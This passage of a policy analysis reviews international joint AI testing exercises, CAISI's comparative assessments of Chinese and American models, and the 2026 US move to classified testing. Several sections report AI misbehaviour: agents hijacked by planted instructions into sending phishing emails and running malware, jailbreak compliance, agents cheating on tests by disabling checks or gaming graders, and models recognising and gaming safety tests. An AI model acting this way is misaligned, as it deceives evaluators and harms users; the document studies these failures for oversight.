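Removing a tool hurt performance less than the testers had expected because the agents found workarounds. Without the Python tool they ran Python from the command line, and without the command line they ran its commands from Python. These workarounds used more tokens. On Intercode, Model F used about 120 times as many without the Python tool. The instructions still mentioned the missing tools, which probably made the tasks harder.

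#### Failures that belonged to the test

The testers used simple programs to search the records for known patterns, had a language model scan some records and read others themselves. Flaws in the test caused some of the failures they found. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and that alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed every attempt at another task, which required a file from the internet that a person with a browser could reach but the agents' computers couldn't.

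The scan found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks and in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hardest tasks may have been hard mainly because the agent couldn't get what it needed from the internet. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, so the faults may also have distorted the comparison between the models.

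The teams running the two strands didn't always use terms in the same way. In Singapore's strand, at least 89% of records were free of hallucination, meaning that the agent had made nothing up. In the UK's strand, hallucination appeared in 66% of Model E's runs and 76% of Model F's. The models and tasks differed, but the gap is so wide that the teams were probably counting different things. The UK team counted any unjustified statement, which would include a hacker's reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

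### What changed between the rounds

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third round as building on the first two. The reports support this for some problems but not others.

| Problem found | Change in a later round | Whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: the institutes used different prompts, length limits and ways of extracting answers | February 2025: members agreed on prompts for the cyber test and used Inspect. July 2025: the cyber testers shared a baseline | It saved time. Nobody has shown that institutes' scores now agree more closely |
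| February 2025: annotators could see the automated grader's marks | July 2025: Singapore kept the marks off the main annotation sheet | Unclear. Seah and colleagues also write that annotators had the marks for reference |
| February 2025: the labels were too coarse | July 2025: annotators chose from a list of outcomes and recorded four aspects of quality | Partly. Readers can tell some clumsy agents from harmful ones, but the main pass rate still mixes them |
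| February 2025: one run per language was too few | Not acted on in Singapore's strand, which again ran each task once. The cyber strand made ten attempts | Luck may explain some of the differences between languages |
| November 2024: members proposed preregistration | Not acted on, as far as the later reports show | No result |

Using single runs again is the hardest of these to excuse. Vij and colleagues had recommended several runs in every language, and the cyber strand of the next exercise showed how often an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails it on the next. The computing time for a second run would have cost little, but the likely obstacle was human labour, since people had to read every record and another 2,800 would have doubled their work. A sensible compromise would have been to run a small sample of tasks five times in each language to measure how much the scores varied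 by chance.

The network also made only partial progress on cultural adaptation. In February, members had agreed that literal translation wasn't enough. In July, some teams changed names and payment systems to suit the country, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that these changes were not comprehensive.

The Network's July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators draws on part of this experience. The rule to keep some questions untouched until the final run addresses a risk raised by the SQuAD2.0 result, and the freedom to vary prompts allows for the kind of tailoring the American team had done. The guidance does not cover agents, although the July 2025 exercise ended with three suggested practices for testing them: trying out settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved.

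UK AISI led the strand that produced the third suggestion. It would have benefited from following that suggestion before July 2026, when faulty instructions in its cyber range contributed to its agents' attacks on outsiders.

### Comparing methods without ranking models

None of the exercises was meant to show which model is safest. The February summary warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is fit for release, and Seah and colleagues explain that agent testing was too new for scores to be the main point.

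This was the right decision given the data. With 156 tasks and one run, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and two honest annotators could disagree on more than that. The decision also made cooperation easier. Any member can download an open model and run a public test on it without an agreement with the developer, and no company has reason to object to a score that nobody can trace to its product.

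The exercises provide little evidence about the models that governments worry about most. Llama-3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were useful to practise on, but the leading closed models have extra layers of protection, such as classifiers. The exercises do not show whether those layers work as well in Telugu as in English.

The joint tests also leave open whether different governments now get the same result from the same test. The first exercise measured this directly and published each institute's score. In the third, UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia all ran the hacking tests, but the published analysis breaks down the results by model and setting, not by institute. Its statistical model includes the effects of tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but not the effect of which institute ran the test. Members may well have fixed the problem they found in 2024, and a table of the three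 institutes' baseline scores would have shown whether they had.

Governments would find it harder to align their secret tests than these public ones. The three institutes compared code and logs for GSM8K, but institutes can do that for a secret test only if they trust each other with the questions.

### Who can run a test

American involvement shrank with each round. The US institute, now CAISI, was one of three leaders in November 2024. In the February 2025 exercise it contributed to the cyber strand, and the copy of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary hosted by Japan lists it with Australia, Singapore and the European Commission among the members that gave input and analysis. The multilingual report doesn't list it as a participant, and neither does the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*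 (2025). In July 2025 it wasn't listed at all, though the other members ran Cybench with code CAISI had written.

That absence was a missed opportunity, because the joint tests of 2024 had produced hacking scores that nobody could compare between the two institutes. By July 2025 UK AISI was running CAISI's version of Cybench. If CAISI had run it too, on the same two models, the public would have had its first direct comparison of the two institutes' hacking tests.

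More members ran tests in each round. Three institutes did so in the first. In the second, Singapore and the UK ran the main tests, and Australia and Japan repeated part of them. In the third, six members ran either a main test or a variation: Singapore, the UK, the AI Office, Australia, France and South Korea. By then eight of the ten founding members had run at least one shared test. The other two, Canada and Kenya, had contributed translation, annotation and analysis, which the exercises needed just as much. These numbers show how many members have started testing, but not how many could test an unreleased model in a secure building, which is much harder than running a public test on an open model.

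*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a wider survey by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, gives a similar picture. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI and finds that most are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries (seven at most) had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

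The assessment's scoring method limits what it can show about testing. It uses six dimensions and 22 indicators, and evaluation shares a dimension with technical safety in general, so a country could do fairly well without being able to test a frontier model. The assessment relies on what countries had made public by 31 August 2026, which favours those with published laws and strategies. It would underrate an institute that does excellent classified work and publishes nothing, and might overrate a very small one with a good website.

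The survey states that it isn't a ranking of countries. Its co-leads are Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, which all develop AI models, so there is reason to check its judgements about the oversight of companies. But its broad finding that technical capacity lags behind institutions fits the results of the Network's own exercises.

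A better way to measure testing capacity would be to give each institute the same model, the same public test and two weeks, and then compare their scores, their logs and the number of faults each team found in the test. The Network did most of this with three institutes in November 2024.

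## How US evaluators compared models from different developers

The Network's members chose not to rank models. In the same period, CAISI published assessments that compared Chinese models with American ones and estimated how far behind the Chinese models were. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points.

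### DeepSeek against four American models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises the first assessment. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

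DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran downloaded copies itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). This kept the test questions from the company, but it left untested any filters the company adds to its service.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 but cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

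The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in simulations. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

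To test for censorship, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The questions are a fair test of Chinese censorship but not of political bias in general, because they wouldn't detect distortions that favour anyone else.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The capability results support the first claim reasonably well, but the tests don't fully support the second, since a company could run DeepSeek's models behind its own filters.

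### The later assessments

CAISI went on to assess four more Chinese models, though it didn't cover the same subjects each time.

| Models assessed | Published | Capability | Cost | Security or safeguards | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
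| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking only | No | Refusal of hacking tasks only | No |

CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions to its censorship test since September, so it warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones. It also ran GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models on the larger set, which let readers compare Kimi with those earlier models.

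In the next assessment, CAISI (2026) introduced harder tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It also reversed the earlier finding on cost, as V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on hacking. UK AISI ran separate tests with different tasks and also found that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

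The security findings on GLM-5.2 were mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. The model also refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks and didn't say the purpose was malicious.

The UK and US institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier GLM-5.2 report had given that model 21.4% on the same benchmark, and the joint report doesn't explain the change. Kimi K3 is well ahead on either figure, but a 2.6-point difference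 could change the ranking of models with closer scores.

CAISI's reports had already stopped covering censorship when an order to stop publishing interrupted them in 2026. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that the omission left a critical gap. The Action Plan gives CAISI some discretion with the words "as appropriate", but censorship was the one subject it named.

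### One score from many tests

CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models lag come from a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions. The theory gives each model i an ability, θᵢ, and each question j a difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. Evaluators can't observe either number directly, so they use a computer to search for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

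In an invented example, two models answer three questions. Results from many other models have already fixed the questions' difficulties at −2, 0 and 2. Model A gets the first two right, and Model B gets only the first right. The best estimate of each model's ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number.

| Question | Model A: result | Model A: chance of success at ability 1.11 | Model B: result | Model B: chance of success at ability −1.11 |
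|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (−2) | Right | 96% | Right | 71% |
| Middling (0) | Right | 75% | Wrong | 25% |
| Hard (2) | Wrong | 29% | Wrong | 4% |
| Total | 2 | 2.00 expected | 1 | 1.00 expected |

The gap in ability is 2.22, so A's odds of solving any given question are about nine times B's (e^2.22). CAISI rescales the numbers so that a 400-point gap means tenfold odds. On that scale, A would lead B by about 385 points.

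This version of the theory gives no extra credit for hard questions. If B had solved only the hardest question instead of the easiest, its estimated ability would be the same. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link the tests, so CAISI can replace a saturated test without restarting its trend. CAISI's scale for V4 Pro drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, although its table of results for V4 Pro has only nine benchmarks.

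It will need to do that often. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology tests and found that many tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks.

CAISI estimates how far a model lags by plotting models' scores against their release dates and checking when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, the highest in the report. Its 460-point lead means it has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

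If American models gained those 460 points in eight months, they improved by about 58 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals about half a month, and it matters much less than the choice of tests.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits V4 Pro badly. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (three in mathematics and one in science), yet its overall score was 199 points lower. The gap would have been different with another mix of tests.

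CAISI changed the mix of domains between its V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports. The V4 Pro report gave equal weight to five domains, including abstract reasoning. On the only test in that domain, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The GLM-5.2 report has no abstract reasoning test. The lag fell from eight months to six between the two reports, but some of that fall may come from dropping a domain in which V4 Pro had done badly.

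### Eight months behind or two?

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. The two assessments differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on public tests of science and mathematics. It did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language (44% against 60%). DeepSeek may have trained the model on material resembling the public tests, but that can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro also did worse on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 hacking challenges (an estimated 32% against 46%). The model was probably weaker at long tasks that require tools, and the science and mathematics tests were too easy to separate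 the best models.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results, which is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. The set could still have been biased, because an agency can often guess which kinds of test a rival will do badly on. Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench.

The choice of American models also affects the comparison. NIST's headline in 2025 compared V3.1 with the best American model, but gpt-oss was a closer match because it is also open-weight. CAISI's Kimi K2 report lists scores for both V3.1 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on all but the two hacking tests, and it beat Opus 4 on three of the eight. The claim that American models led almost everywhere therefore applied mainly to GPT-5.

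For the cost comparison with V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is sensible for a customer looking for similar quality at a similar price, but it removes expensive American models before the comparison starts. Even without those models, the result favoured DeepSeek. CAISI used the developers' listed prices, although it had tested V4 Pro on cloud machines that it controlled. A customer who pays DeepSeek's price gets DeepSeek's own service, which may behave slightly differently.

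In its capability tests for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI switched off the outer filters on the American models but didn't remove any model's trained refusals, which made the comparison of ability fairer. For the safeguard tests, it switched the American filters back on and ran the Chinese models without any, because people who download a Chinese model would, it said, run it that way. CAISI acknowledged that the companies' own services might give different results, especially on security.

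That is the right comparison for judging what an attacker could do. Someone with the weights can also remove all of a model's refusals, so CAISI treats its results for open models as a lower bound on misuse. But these tests mix the effect of open release with the difference between countries. Running the same safeguard tests on an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would be the simplest way to separate the two.

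CAISI took some steps to be fair to the Chinese developers. It reproduced some of their published scores to check that it had set up the models correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also controlled the token budgets, using an unusual weighting. A token that the model writes counts in full, while one that it reads counts as 25% of a token the first time and 2% each time after that. Agents constantly reread their own history, so CAISI's budget of a million weighted tokens might cover tens of millions of ordinary ones and isn't necessarily smaller than UK AISI's budgets.

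Evaluation awareness could also distort a comparison of behaviour. If one country's models recognise tests more often, they may look safer only because they behave more safely when they recognise a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. One of them, V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

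The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed to an independent index on which the gap between the US and China has stayed roughly constant, while CAISI's chart shows it widening. The two charts don't necessarily conflict, because a steady eight-month lag becomes a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. CAISI described the American lead as tending to be roughly eight months.

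It is reasonable to suspect CAISI of favoring American companies, since it must report on foreign rivals to a secretary who wants America to dominate. But an agency set on flattering those companies would be unlikely to report, as CAISI did, that V4 Pro was cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. The duty to report on foreign rivals probably had more influence on which models CAISI wrote about than on what it said about them. Its reports use American models as the standard of comparison, so the public learns less about those models' faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. American models may do so too, but CAISI has no similar duty to publish what it finds in them.

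### When a model cheats on the test

In December 2025, CAISI published an account of two ways agents had cheated on its tests. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Some models crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Others switched off the checks in a coding task or wrote code that worked only for the test.

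Agents have many opportunities to cheat because they can write and run programs. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool that gives each transcript to a language model with a list of known ways to cheat. CAISI built it because there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. The list includes examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating, plus a category for new kinds of cheating.

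An evaluator that finds cheating has to decide how to score it. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A solves 50 honestly and passes two more by cheating, while Model B solves 46 honestly and cheats on ten.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 52% | 56% | B leads |
| Count cheating as failure | 50% | 46% | A leads |
| Leave out tasks where the model cheated | 50 of 98, or 51.0% | 46 of 90, or 51.1% | Level |

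The first rule rewards cheating. The third inflates the score of a model that cheats on the tasks it finds hardest, because those tasks drop out of its average. The second seems best for a ranking, although it may understate B's ability, since B might have solved some of the ten tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. If the developer has withdrawn the model by then, the evaluator can at least publish the scores under more than one rule.

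### What face recognition tests can teach

NIST's tests of rival companies' face recognition software go back to 2000, long before it had an AI safety institute, and they avoid several of the problems above. Developers give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers haven't seen. The programs can be made stricter or laxer, so NIST compares how often each one misses a genuine match when all of them have the same rate of false matches (mistaking two strangers for the same person). Because the photographs stay secret, NIST can use them again in later rounds to see whether the technology has improved.

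CAISI can do much of this with open-weight AI models, because it can download them, run them on machines it controls and keep the questions to itself. It can't do this with the leading closed models. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it had to send its private questions to those services. It kept the questions from Z.ai entirely. If an American company kept such questions and trained on them, its next model would gain an unfair advantage over the Chinese ones. A contract can forbid this, but NIST's face recognition tests don't have to rely on one.

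Face recognition tests also have clear right answers, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The software can't look up the answer online, and its score doesn't depend much on the tools around it. NIST stresses that when an agent is tested, both the task and the scoring have to resist the model's attempts to subvert them, which secret data alone won't achieve.

In July 2026, NIST introduced its AI Technology Evaluation platform, which it says is meant to give researchers a sequestered testbed, or closed-off environment for running evaluations. The platform extends the face recognition approach to AI more widely. For closed frontier models, it would keep test questions from leaking only if developers agreed to put their models inside it.

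### A government test held by a company

CAISI has also worked with a company to write secret questions. In October 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark it had built with CAISI. The government chose its subject, chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. All the questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one.

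Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error for a score of 50% is about four percentage points, so the best models' lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts' assessments. Even when the models identified that a question might be dual-use, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

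That last result is the most useful one for judging safeguards. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because a more accurate model is more helpful to honest and dishonest chemists alike. Sehwag also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but measuring that would require an uplift study.

Scale keeps the questions secret, but its customers build the models that DualChem is meant to test. Scale AI's *Scale at ICML 2026* (2026) claims that the company powers 90% of the world's leading developers of generative AI, and the encyclopaedia article *Scale AI* puts Meta's stake in it at 49%. There is no evidence that Scale has leaked a question or favoured a customer. But a developer with no connection to Scale has to trust a company that works for its competitors, and a single leak would make later scores much harder to believe.

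The government benefited from the arrangement because Scale knows how to build large tests quickly, while CAISI has a small budget and urgent work in other fields. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the company could build similar tests in any subject the government wanted, and that the government itself should analyse the results and decide policy.

CAISI can do that properly only if it can run the test without Scale. It should have its own copy of the questions and run the models itself, and Scale should keep staff who have seen the questions away from its work for developers. CAISI could also write a smaller set of questions that Scale never sees. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on equally hard ones from CAISI, that would suggest that some of Scale's questions had leaked.

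## The US move to classified testing in 2026

At the start of 2026, CAISI was the main US body that tested frontier models before release and told the public about their abilities. In June, President Trump gave the leading role in judging models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service. The NSA's test is classified, and CAISI has since stopped publishing.

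### A director removed after four days

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. The institute came out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the institute, renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. Because that role rests on his decision, another official could revoke it.

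In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, but the White House forced him out four days later. The administration was feuding with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

The dismissal is well documented, but the reported motive comes from unnamed sources. CNews' *Директор по ИИ в администрации Трампа подал в отставку, проработав три месяца* (2026), a Russian trade press article, attributes the Anthropic explanation to the Washington Post's sources. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, attributes it to "some officials". If these sources are right, CAISI has a recruiting problem, because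 many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to at a company that makes them.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. On 5 May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In its announcement, NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that experts from several agencies gave it regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The count suggests that CAISI was busy, but it isn't directly comparable with the 30 or more models that UK AISI had tested by March, since one model can go through several evaluations.

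Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. The text is still available on a press release service. The Hindustan Times article, again citing unnamed people, says White House officials wanted the announcement taken down while they finished an executive order. Neither account says that the agreements ended, and CAISI continued testing.

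### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump called off a first signing of the order because, he said, he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. He signed it on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary procedure around it:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities.
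2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
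4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult CAISI's parent, NIST, and other bodies on the whole scheme, but the NSA director isn't required to consult NIST about the threshold.

The order leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" straight after a passage about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and someone else could decide whether a given model has crossed it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take the order to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Who applies the threshold matters because a model's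 cyber score can depend heavily on its token budget, so whoever chooses the budget may decide the result.

The 30-day window in the order ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before public release. News reports often describe the window as ending at public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would comply. A full 30 days would be generous by the standards of UK AISI, which once had less than a week with a new Claude model. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in the commentary that agencies should get the whole period, partly because they will want to use the model for defence during the same weeks.

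The order's section on testing ends with a clause stating that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A company can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The order also doesn't say what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. Presumably the government would ask the developer to delay release or choose its partners carefully, and the developer would have to decide whether refusing was worth straining its relationship with the government.

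The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the commentary, worries about models that companies never release but use internally, for instance to speed up their own research. The order ties the window to a planned release, so such a model might never enter it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark will get.

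### The halt to publication

A week after the signing, the Hindustan Times article, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The article said some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. Some were also annoyed that the order seemed to tell a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

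OpenAI, whose products CAISI tests, sided with CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024 and could sensibly prefer a tester it knew. Analysts also thought that companies might worry about security officials calling a model risky and slowing its release.

Despite the halt, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, one of GLM-5.2 and another, with UK AISI, of Kimi K3. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

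The public lost little information about American models when testing became classified, because CAISI had been publishing little about them. Its last detailed public report on a new American model was the joint report on o1 in December 2024. After that, its reports included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. But those comparisons let outsiders place models from different companies on one scale, and the government has published nothing to replace them.

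### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Straight Arrow News reported that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign users. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Lutnick then lifted them, saying that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

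Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models, and in the same month his administration used export controls against two of them. The order and the controls are legally separate, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing would notice both.

CAISI's role in this is unclear. Transformer writes that CAISI "seems to have tested the model itself" days before the model went offline, and that Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Neither CAISI nor Anthropic has said publicly what those tests found.

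The decision was formally the Commerce Department's, which is CAISI's parent. According to Transformer, however, it emerged from a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, the former AI czar; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; several business leaders; and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and Fall is not on it. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

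Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. That is probably right about the politics, but there is less evidence on whether the results mattered at all. The block came days after the test, and a bad result could have alarmed officials who never spoke to the testers. The public can't tell whether the decision relied on the test.

Less is documented about GPT-5.6. According to CNews, OpenAI said in June that it had agreed to the government's request to limit the series to a group of trusted partners. The administration later approved its release. This resembles the procedure in the executive order, except that the benchmark and the framework weren't due until August. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to this decision too, and mentions no CAISI test of GPT-5.6.

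Transformer also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The British testers may have been better at finding faults, or CAISI may have spent its time measuring what the models could do, or it may have reported faults in a form the companies couldn't publish. A sudden loss of skill at CAISI seems the least likely explanation, because it had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent only a year earlier.

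In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. Its named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. Fall resigned the same month, after three months in the job, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head.

### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

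The administration met its 1 August deadline. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed the framework was complete but would not give details. The benchmark and threshold were classified. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the framework itself wasn't classified, but the White House kept it private.

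Reports differ on how much the companies knew about the framework. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported on 4 August in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that those companies and Meta had not yet seen details ahead of a briefing that day. Both could be true if the draft was vague or the final version was different. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, in which case it may have kept some of CAISI's methods.

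Smaller developers had a worse problem. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't easily judge whether to volunteer. But Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only top-tier American models, so most small developers might never need to know the rules.

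By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

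### A new name and new bosses

In September 2026, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to match. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the force would answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

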